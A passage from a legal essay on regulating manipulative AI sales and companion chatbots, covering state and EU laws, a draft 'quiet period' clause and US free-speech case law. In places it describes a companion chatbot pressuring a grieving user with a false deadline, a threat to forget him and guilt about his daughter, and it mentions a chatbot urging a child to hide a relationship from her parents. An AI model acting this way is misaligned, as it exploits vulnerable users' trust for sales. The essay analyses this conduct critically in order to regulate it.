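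Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent AI companions from sending messages of loneliness, distress or guilt when a minor wants to leave or delete an account. Operators must also prevent rewards designed to keep a minor talking. An injured user can claim at least $1,000 per violation, which makes a small case worth bringing. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does a similar one in Washington, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). For adults, Oregon's law requires a notice and a procedure for handling suicide risk, but does not limit how much a companion can pressure them.

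Article 5 of the EU's AI Act protects adults too. It prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A second ban covers exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Figueroa criticises Article 5 for depending on bad intentions, which is only partly right. Unless a technique is subliminal, it must be purposefully manipulative or deceptive, but distorting behaviour can be either its objective or its effect. The larger obstacle for Leonard is the size of the harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 recognise financial harm, and the Act's preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, but a single payment of $120 is unlikely to qualify. Figueroa is therefore right to prefer consumer law, whose test for aggressive selling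 does not require significant harm.

Since 19 June 2026, people in the EU who buy financial services online through a chatbot or similar tool have also had the right to ask for a human before they sign, and in justified cases afterwards. If the homeowner borrows $14,000 for her roof, she could use this right to interrupt the chatbot's pitch, but she would have to ask, and the human would work for the lender. The planned Digital Fairness Act could address manipulative design more generally, but it is not yet law. The Commission scheduled its proposal for the end of 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text.

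In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that directly addressed emotional pressure on adults. The draft prohibited using "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions, and required an easy way to leave and a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. These provisions fit companion apps well, though "unreasonable" gives officials a lot of discretion over what adults may choose.

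| Rule | Notice or pressure | Leonard's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Maine and New Jersey | Notice | Allowed if the app gives any notice required |
| California SB 243 | Notice and safety | Allowed |
| California SB 1119, from July 2027 | Both, for children | Probably a violation, but only if the app does not determine ages |
| Utah, mental-health chatbots | Notice, and limits on tailored advertising | Restricted only if the app offers mental-health support |
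| Oregon SB 1546, from January 2027 | Notice for all, pressure for minors | Allowed |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Pressure | Probably too little harm |
| EU right to a human | Pressure, if the customer asks | Does not apply |
| China's draft of December 2025 | Both | Probably a violation |

### A draft clause for companions that sell upgrades

A legislature that wanted to protect Leonard could borrow from several of these laws. The clause below is a preventive ban, and whether an American court would uphold it is a separate question.

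1. *Covered conversation.* This section applies to a conversation with a chatbot that its operator promotes for companionship or emotional support, or designs to sustain a personal relationship. It does not apply to a chatbot that only provides customer service.

2. *Trigger.* A quiet period begins when the user describes grief, loneliness, illness or money trouble, or tries to end the conversation. It lasts 24 hours. If the user refuses or postpones an offer, it lasts 30 days.

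3. *Prohibited acts.* During a quiet period, the operator must not let the chatbot raise or recommend a purchase. At any time, the operator must not let the chatbot:
   - present payment as necessary to keep its affection, its company or the user's shared memories
   - discourage the user from consulting someone else about a purchase
   - set a deadline of less than seven days
   - use what the user has confided to choose the timing or wording of an offer.

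4. *Exceptions.* The chatbot may answer a user's question about prices. The operator may state the price and contents of a plan in a plain notice, outside the chatbot's voice, if its timing and wording do not depend on what the user has confided. If the operator intends to delete a user's stored conversations, it must give 30 days' notice and let the user save a copy.

5. *Proof.* The regulator must show that the chatbot sent a prohibited message, but not that the message caused harm. The operator must keep each offer for two years, with its price, the instructions behind it, any stored facts the chatbot used and the conversation for an hour before and after. It must give the user a copy on request, and the regulator a copy if the user complains or a court orders it. If the operator cannot produce the record, the court will presume that the user's account is accurate. A user who buys within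 24 hours of a prohibited message may cancel within 60 days for a full refund.

Leonard's remark about the quiet house would start a quiet period, so the chatbot would break the rule by mentioning the yearly plan at all. The midnight deadline, the threat to forget him and the comment about his daughter would also be violations. He postponed the offer by saying he would ask her in the morning, so the chatbot's last attempt to close the sale would be another violation. An investigator could establish all of this from the transcript without deciding how tired or lonely he was. To prove that the operator had timed the offer to his grief, the investigator would also need the chatbot's instructions and stored facts.

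The quiet period makes the clause broader than SB 1119, which concerns how a companion frames a purchase. An operator could train a companion to tell Leonard it would love more time with him, without claiming that he had to pay to keep it. The draft clause would bar the companion from raising the subject that night, however it phrased the offer.

The quiet period would also cause the most trouble for operators. A chatbot can easily recognise "my wife died", but "long day" is ambiguous. Companion apps in California must already have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, so some monitoring is feasible, but everyday sadness is more common and much vaguer. Many operators would probably decide it was safer to make every offer in a plain notice. The companion would then rarely sell anything, which is close to Figueroa's wider proposal, except that users could still ask it about prices.

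This limit would hurt some users. Someone who would gladly pay to keep their conversations might ignore a plain notice and act only if the companion brought it up. The requirement to warn users and let them save a copy reduces that harm but does not remove it. An operator could also make the free plan run out of messages so often that the notices themselves pressured users, so the regulator should look at how the plans work as well as what the chatbot writes.

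The periods of 24 hours, seven days and 30 days are guesses. Before finalizing them, a regulator could ask operators to apply the clause to a random half of their adult users for three months. If the clause works, the reversal rate should be lower in that half. If sales fall but the reversal rate does not, the clause is probably blocking purchases that people wanted. In that case, the legislature should shorten the quiet period or limit the clause to deadlines and threats.

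## Testing the limit against free-speech law

If a new state law forced a roofing company to switch off its sales chatbot, the company could sue, and the state would have to justify the law under the First Amendment. The strength of the justification required depends mostly on the kind of speech the law restricts. Sales talk is the easiest to restrict, and political argument is among the hardest.

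### The Central Hudson test

In *Central Hudson* (1980), an electricity company challenged a New York rule that banned advertising meant to increase electricity use. The Supreme Court struck the rule down using a four-step test that courts still apply to restrictions on commercial speech.

1. The speech must concern something lawful and must not be misleading. Otherwise the state may ban it without further justification. If the roofer's midnight deadline is false, the company loses here.

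2. The state must have a substantial interest in restricting the speech. The court considers only the reasons the state actually gives, and does not invent better ones for it.

3. The restriction must directly advance that interest. The state has to show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it to a material degree.

4. The restriction must not go much further than it needs to. Since 1989 the Supreme Court has required only a reasonable fit here, so a rule can survive even if somebody can think of a slightly narrower one.

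New York's advertising ban passed the third step because less advertising would plausibly reduce demand for electricity. It failed the fourth because it also covered advertisements for efficient appliances that would not have increased total consumption.

A rule that makes a seller state a fact usually faces an easier test, set out in the second half of *Zauderer*. There the Court let Ohio require the lawyer's advertisement to mention that clients who lost might owe legal costs. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, most disclosure laws survive when courts apply this test, but the same requirement can fare very differently if the judge decides the speech is not commercial. A state could therefore probably require the roofer's chatbot to identify itself as AI, although the experiments suggest such a label would do little good.

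### An accountant who telephoned businesses

In the Supreme Court case *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), a ban on live solicitation failed the third step. Scott Fane had built an accounting practice in New Jersey by telephoning executives of small and medium-sized businesses and arranging to meet them. He then moved to Florida, where the state's accountancy board prohibited uninvited visits and calls to prospective clients. Most businesses already had an accountant, so Fane had to explain to each one why it should switch. He planned to charge less than the going rate.

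The Court ruled for Fane by eight votes to one. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, accepted that Florida had a substantial interest in protecting clients from fraud and pressure and in keeping auditors independent. But the board had no studies, or even anecdotes, showing that solicitation by accountants caused these problems. It could have looked for examples in other states, since 21 had no specific restrictions on it and only three besides Florida banned it completely.

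The board's main evidence was a statement by a former chairman, who believed that accountants solicit only when they are short of work and might then "bend the rules" to please a client. The board also cited a 1981 report by the accountants' professional institute, but the institute had found no persuasive evidence that uninvited solicitation led to false claims or oppressive conduct. Other publications suggested that auditors were more likely to lose their independence to a longstanding client than to a new one.

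Florida argued that it needed a preventive ban because these conversations took place in private offices. Kennedy replied that *Ohralik* allowed such a ban only where the circumstances were "inherently conducive to overreaching". Fane's clients were experienced executives who met him in their own offices at times they chose. They already had accountants whose advice they could compare with his, and usually checked his references before hiring him. Fane also had a reason to behave well, because he wanted long-term clients who would recommend him to others.

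Kennedy saw value in live contact for buyers as well as sellers. A buyer can question the seller, explain what she needs, negotiate and find out how the service compares with others, which matters most for services that differ from one customer to the next. The roofer's chatbot offers several of these benefits, but it doesn't let the homeowner meet the people who will work on her roof, a benefit Kennedy also mentioned.

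Justice O'Connor dissented because she thought states should be able to stop members of a learned profession from behaving like ordinary salespeople, even if no client was harmed. She also thought the decision was inconsistent with *Ohralik*. A lawyer's power over a client comes partly from expertise, she argued, and an accountant can overawe people in the same way. Most American businesses are small, and the average owner may be no more sophisticated than someone wealthy enough to hire an accountant for her personal affairs. A reasonable legislator could believe that many solicitations were dangerous and that nobody could identify the dangerous ones in advance.

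Her argument about expertise fits AI well. In the British political experiments, the AI persuaded people mainly by producing more information than they could easily check, and it did not need training as an advocate to do this. Her argument about identifying dangerous solicitations fits less well. Ohio could not know what a lawyer would say at a bedside, but a regulator with access to a chatbot's instructions can see whether the operator has told it to resume its sales pitch after every refusal.

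### The evidence a state would need about chatbots

After *Edenfield*, a state defending a ban needs evidence about the sales it wants to restrict, and comparing chatbots to Ohralik isn't enough. Complaints and transcripts from that trade would be a start, but comparing reversal rates after letters, chats and visits would be much better. The state should also test the rule on some customers first, because the third step concerns both whether the harm exists and whether the rule works.

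The experiments on sponsored books and political opinions would help defend the limit, but the operator's lawyers would point out that no participant made an expensive purchase. A court might reasonably doubt that the results are strong evidence about the sale of a $14,000 roof.

The standard is less demanding than it may sound. Two years after Fane won, Florida successfully defended its 30-day rule for lawyers' letters with surveys and angry complaints, over Kennedy's objection that the evidence was poor. A state probably doesn't need a randomised trial, but if it has only a few complaints, it risks losing before stricter judges.

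The outcome of a challenge depends on the customers as much as the technology. A chatbot that sells accounting software to a finance director resembles Fane, because its customer can consult colleagues and compare products for a month. Leonard's companion is closer to Ohralik. The Court limited *Edenfield* to solicitation "in the business context", so a state could lose a challenge from the software company and still enforce a similar rule against the companion's operator.

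### A coach's letter to eighth-grade boys

In *Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association v. Brentwood Academy* (2007), the Supreme Court divided over how far *Ohralik* extends. Brentwood was a private school with a strong football team. In 1997 its coach wrote to eighth-grade boys who had agreed to attend the school but had not yet enrolled. He invited them to spring practice, told them getting involved soon would be to their advantage, and signed the letter "Your Coach". The association, which ran school sports in Tennessee, prohibited undue influence in recruiting. It fined Brentwood $3,000 and excluded its football and boys' basketball teams from the playoffs for two years.

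All nine justices rejected Brentwood's First Amendment claim, but for different reasons. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices in this part of his opinion, applied *Ohralik*. He compared a coach who contacts an eighth-grader to a lawyer who chases an ambulance, because both can exploit a person who is easy to influence. He contrasted appeals to the general public with "direct, personalized communication in a coercive setting".

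Kennedy, also writing for four justices, called this approach a "dramatic expansion" of *Ohralik* and pointed out that the Court had already refused to extend the decision to accountants. He thought the association could enforce its rule because Brentwood had chosen to join it and accept its conditions. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed only with the result, because he thought the association was not part of the government and so the First Amendment did not apply.

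The case therefore gives a state two arguments for extending *Ohralik* to AI, neither very strong. Stevens was writing about a coach who had sent a letter, so his reasoning did not depend on the speaker being a lawyer or being in the room. A companion chatbot's message is also direct and personalised, and it may reach someone as eager to please the chatbot as those boys were to please their coach. But only four justices accepted this reasoning, and none of them is still on the Court.

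The other argument comes from a part of the opinion that eight justices joined, where Stevens wrote that the Court needed no empirical data to accept that hard-sell tactics aimed at middle-school pupils could lead to exploitation. A state might make the same appeal to common sense about children and chatbots. However, the Court was considering the rules of an association that schools join voluntarily, and a roofing company has not agreed to any such rules. Unlike a state, a private platform such as ChatGPT can forbid pressure tactics as a condition of using its service without having to satisfy the First Amendment.

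### Whether AI output is speech

All of this assumes that a chatbot's words are speech. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to make that assumption in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had become attached to a chatbot on its app that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output because users had a right to receive it.

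Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, since a seller can often defend its customers' interests in court. She compared the company to a beer vendor who had challenged a law on who could buy beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. The company had likened its characters to those in video games without explaining the similarity. She also cited an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions about content to an AI tool.

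Conway refused in July 2025 to let the company appeal immediately, according to Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026). The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed her decision. The decision was also narrower than some headlines suggested. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes the words "at this stage", which left room for a different answer once the company had made a fuller argument.

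Courts have not settled the matter since, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* noted in July 2026. In October, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University was still arguing in federal court that free speech did not protect OpenAI from her lawsuit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

In the closest recent ruling, in August, a federal judge refused to block California's restrictions on personalised social media feeds for children. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that the judge regarded such a feed as a "mirror" of the user's interests and not as speech. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the law in court, argues that removing hateful posts expresses a view but ranking posts by whatever keeps people watching does not. A chatbot is harder to describe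 as a mirror because it writes new sentences instead of selecting other people's posts.

#### Speakers and listeners

Several groups think Conway was wrong. FIRE argued in a brief that she had broken with the courts' long practice of protecting new media. It also warns that, without such protection, officials could dictate what chatbots tell people, and points to the pressure on one company over a ranking unflattering to President Trump. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from AEI, a think tank that favours limited government, makes a similar criticism. That paper and Calvert's *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not* (2026) both rely on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children.

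Lyons uses the same case to argue that speech can be protected even if nobody composes the words at the moment they appear. The Court protected the game even though its characters respond to the player. In his view, protection depends on whether the output communicates something, which a chatbot's replies clearly do.

TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies on developers' editorial control and on the public's right to receive information. Barthold, who wrote for TechFreedom earlier in the year, explained that right at a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026). He said Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle has no First Amendment rights. Barthold also considers a developer's decision about how often a chatbot should disagree with its user to be expressive. By that logic, a decision about how many times the chatbot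 should ask for a sale is also expressive.

Others are more doubtful. Thayer asks who is speaking when a chatbot encourages a child to fall in love with it and hide this from her parents. Megan Iorio of EPIC told the September panel that some of developers' choices are expressive but many are not, and that the hard part is telling them apart. Some critics go further and argue that a language model predicts words without meaning anything by them, so its output is not speech.

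Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that AI has no free-speech rights of its own, but that restricting it can violate the rights of people who use it to speak or who want to read what it produces. A false advertisement is unprotected whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Sunstein's position seems the most workable, because a court would not have to decide what a chatbot means and could deal with most sales chatbots fairly simply. Barrett's doubt was about software that makes choices its owner has not made. The roofer made the relevant choice by telling the chatbot to sell roofs, so its pitch is the company's speech, much as a brochure from an advertising agency would be. A state that wants to restrict sales chatbots should therefore prepare to satisfy *Central Hudson* and not expect to win by arguing that nobody is speaking.

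Listeners' rights help the operator less in these cases than they do when someone asks a chatbot about politics. The homeowner has a right to hear what the roofer charges, but her interest in receiving information doesn't obviously extend to hearing the same offer again after she has refused it.

### Professional conversation after Chiles v. Salazar

In March 2026 the Supreme Court made it harder for states to treat conversation as conduct. *Chiles v. Salazar* concerned a Colorado law that banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talked with her clients, argued that the law censored her. The Court ruled eight to one that the lower courts must apply strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. SCOTUSblog reported that the majority strongly hinted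 that the law would fail.

Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that Colorado had taken sides, because its law let counsellors support a client's identity but not help the client try to change it. According to *The First Amendment in Therapy*, the Court also rejected the argument that the law regulated only professional conduct. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* criticises the decision for treating words that are part of medical care as expressing a viewpoint, and warns that it could weaken states' power to protect children.

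*Chiles* does not overrule *Ohralik*. Ohralik's words led to a contract, which a state has its own reasons to regulate, while in Chiles's sessions the talk was the whole service. In 2018 the Court cited *Ohralik* as an example of a permissible rule on professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. But after *Chiles*, a legislature would be unwise to assume that calling a chatbot's conversation "product design" avoids the First Amendment.

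Chiles v. Salazar is a greater threat to rules that let a chatbot argue only one side of an issue. The Daily Signal's *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar*, written by a supporter of the ruling, suggests that Justice Elena Kagan's separate opinion invites states to try again with a law that restricts a subject without favouring a view. A law on AI counselling would also need to avoid favouring a view.

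An operator could challenge even the draft clause for companion apps as viewpoint discrimination, because it would let Leonard's chatbot encourage him to ask his daughter about the subscription but forbid it to discourage him. The state would answer that it was protecting a buyer during a sale and wasn't taking a side on whether he should ask her. I expect most judges would accept this, but a safer draft would require the operator to keep the offer open until he had time to ask her, whatever the chatbot said about asking.

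### When a rule depends on content

Courts are more likely to uphold a rule that applies regardless of what people say. A law against telephoning anyone after 9 p.m. is content-neutral because it treats a pollster and a roofer alike, whereas a law against discussing roofs after 9 p.m. is content-based because it restricts a particular subject.

Bans on live solicitation are hard to classify as content-based or content-neutral, because an official has to listen to a call to know whether the caller asked for anything. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court explained that this alone does not make a rule content-based. A restriction on solicitation can be neutral if it does not single out a topic or viewpoint. But in *Edenfield*, Justice Kennedy seriously doubted that a complete ban on commercial solicitation could count as neutral. Either way, courts will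 normally apply the *Central Hudson* test to a rule that covers only sales.

Exemptions can expose a restriction to a free-speech challenge. Congress once let callers use artificial or recorded voices to collect debts owed to the government while restricting such calls on other subjects. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Court struck down the exemption because it favoured one kind of message, but left the restriction in place for everyone else, including the political consultants who had sued. A state could conclude that a rule on uninvited AI calls is legally safer without exemptions for favoured callers.

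Courts disagree about laws that target harmful features. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, found in November 2025 that a Florida law on addictive social media features for children was probably content-neutral, according to *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog. In *NetChoice v. Griffin*, a federal judge in Arkansas ruled against a law on social media addiction, and AEI draws the opposite lesson from that case, that aiming at harmful results does not make a law neutral. A rule that forbids a chatbot to continue a pitch after a refusal looks fairly neutral, but a rule that forbids it to appeal to loneliness looks less so, because it depends on what the chatbot writes.

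### Political and charitable persuasion

A chatbot that argues for a candidate proposes no transaction, so *Central Hudson* does not apply. If a state restricts the chatbot because of its message, the law faces strict scrutiny. In *Brown*, California's psychological studies did not meet that standard because they showed a correlation between violent games and aggression but did not prove that the games caused it.

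The experiments on political chatbots are better evidence of cause, because the researchers assigned people to conversations at random. But they would not justify a ban, because they show that people changed their minds, and a state has no legitimate interest in preventing that. Even when political speech is deceptive, a state has less power to restrict it than it has over deception in a sale. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a federal judge struck down Hawaii's ban on "materially deceptive" election media because it restricted political speech according to its content and speaker.

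Charities also receive strong protection, even though they ask for money. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of past collections had reached the charities. The Court reasoned that a request for a donation is usually intertwined with an argument for the cause. But it suggested that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals, and has since confirmed that states may punish those who lie to donors. Requiring a charity's chatbot to identify itself is therefore much more likely to survive a free-speech challenge than forbidding it to speak.

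A seller can't avoid the *Central Hudson* test just by adding other subjects to its pitch. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), students wanted to host parties in their dormitories where a company sold housewares. The seller also talked about managing money and running a home, but the Court still treated the parties as commercial speech because nothing required her to combine those subjects with the sales pitch. The operator of Leonard's companion could likewise comfort him without selling him a subscription, so a rule on the sales pitch would not stop the comfort.

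### A ban on all AI sales conversations

Suppose a state enacts this rule: "No business may use an AI system to sell goods or services in conversation." The roofing company sues, and the court applies *Central Hudson*.

At the first step, the state can point to false deadlines and invented facts, but the ban also covers chatbots that give accurate answers about hail damage, so the test continues. The state easily passes the second step because protecting buyers from deception and pressure is a substantial interest.

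The third step is harder. The state can show that a chatbot told to sell steers many more people than a search page does. The company can reply that a chatbot with neutral instructions barely had that effect in the same experiment, and that the ban covers both. It can add that homeowners would go back to human salespeople, whose conduct led the FTC to write the Cooling-Off Rule. Without a study showing that buyers are better off with those salespeople than with chatbots, the state can't show that the ban will reduce the harm.

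Even if a judge accepted this, the ban would fail the fourth step. The state could forbid short deadlines, require a pause before payment or make the chatbot accept a refusal, but has tried none of these. *Ohralik* would not support the ban, because asking a chatbot about shingles on a weekday afternoon is not inherently conducive to overreaching. The homeowner started the conversation, as clients do when they visit a lawyer's office.

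The company might also argue for a stricter test than *Central Hudson*, since the ban singles out a type of speaker. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court applied "heightened" scrutiny to a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using certain prescription records in their marketing. The Court did not need to decide how much stricter this was, because Vermont would have lost under *Central Hudson* too. The ban here would also fail *Central Hudson*, so a stricter test would not change the result.

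### A ban on uninvited AI contact after an accident

A second state chooses a narrower rule: "For 30 days after an accident, no business may use an AI system to telephone an injured person, or to start a text conversation with her, in order to sell a service connected with the accident, unless she has asked to hear from that business." The injured person may still start a chat herself, and businesses may advertise and send ordinary letters where other rules allow.

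A law firm challenges the rule. The firm offers truthful information, so it passes the first step. The state passes the second because the Supreme Court has accepted both of the state's aims, preventing undue influence and protecting privacy.

For telephone calls, the state has a good argument at the third step. The listener is injured, did not invite the call, and must answer or hang up. These circumstances are close to those in *Ohralik*, where the Supreme Court let Ohio presume harm. The firm will object that no experiment has tested AI calls to accident victims, and that people may find it easier to hang up on a machine. The state should answer with complaints, recordings of calls and a survey of people who received them, rather than rely only on the resemblance to *Ohralik*.

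The limit is harder to defend for text messages. The firm will cite *Shapero*, since a reader can put down her phone as easily as a letter. The state can reply that an AI, unlike a letter, can respond to what she says. It can add that the Court upheld a 30-day wait even for letters when Florida had evidence that they upset people, which is why the limit here is 30 days. A permanent ban on texts would lose most of this support.

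The rule does well on the fourth step because it lasts only a short time and leaves the victim several ways to find a lawyer. An opt-out list would restrict less speech, but it would not prevent the first call, and few people join such a list in case they have a car crash.

The rule's greatest weakness is that it does not cover human callers. If a person may telephone the victim the same afternoon, the firm will argue that the rule only changes who disturbs her. In *Rubin v. Coors Brewing* (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on printing alcohol content on beer labels, partly because exemptions elsewhere in the law defeated its purpose. Many states already forbid lawyers to make such calls, but they might not forbid roofers, repair shops or clinics to do so. The state could extend the rule to human callers, or prove that AI makes the problem much larger by letting one firm call every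 victim in the state in one morning. The rule should also cover an insurer's chatbot that asks the victim to sign away her claim, because otherwise it would give the insurer a month's head start.

With those changes and some real evidence, the ban on calls would probably survive, and the ban on texts would have a reasonable chance. Federal law already forbids most AI calls without prior consent, so the new rule would mainly affect texts, where the constitutional argument for it is weaker.

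### How European law weighs the same limits

European courts ask whether a restriction is proportionate, and they give governments more freedom to restrict advertising than political speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society for, among other things, protecting the rights of others. In *Casado Coca v. Spain* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights let a bar association discipline a lawyer for advertising his services, which American states had been unable to forbid since *Bates*.

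Complete bans on solicitation can still fail in court. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a French rule that, much like Florida's, prohibited accountants from approaching possible clients uninvited. The court relied on an EU law on services, which does not let member states completely prohibit advertising by regulated professions, whereas Fane had won in the US Supreme Court on free-speech grounds.

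European judges have also begun to decide whether an AI system's words belong to the company that runs it. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that a Munich court had ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries, which the court treated as Google's own content. If courts treat a sales chatbot's words the same way, the company can hardly deny responsibility for what the chatbot tells a customer. The company would also have a better claim to freedom of expression if a government tried to silence the chatbot, but European courts would have to weigh that claim against the customer's right to decide without undue pressure.
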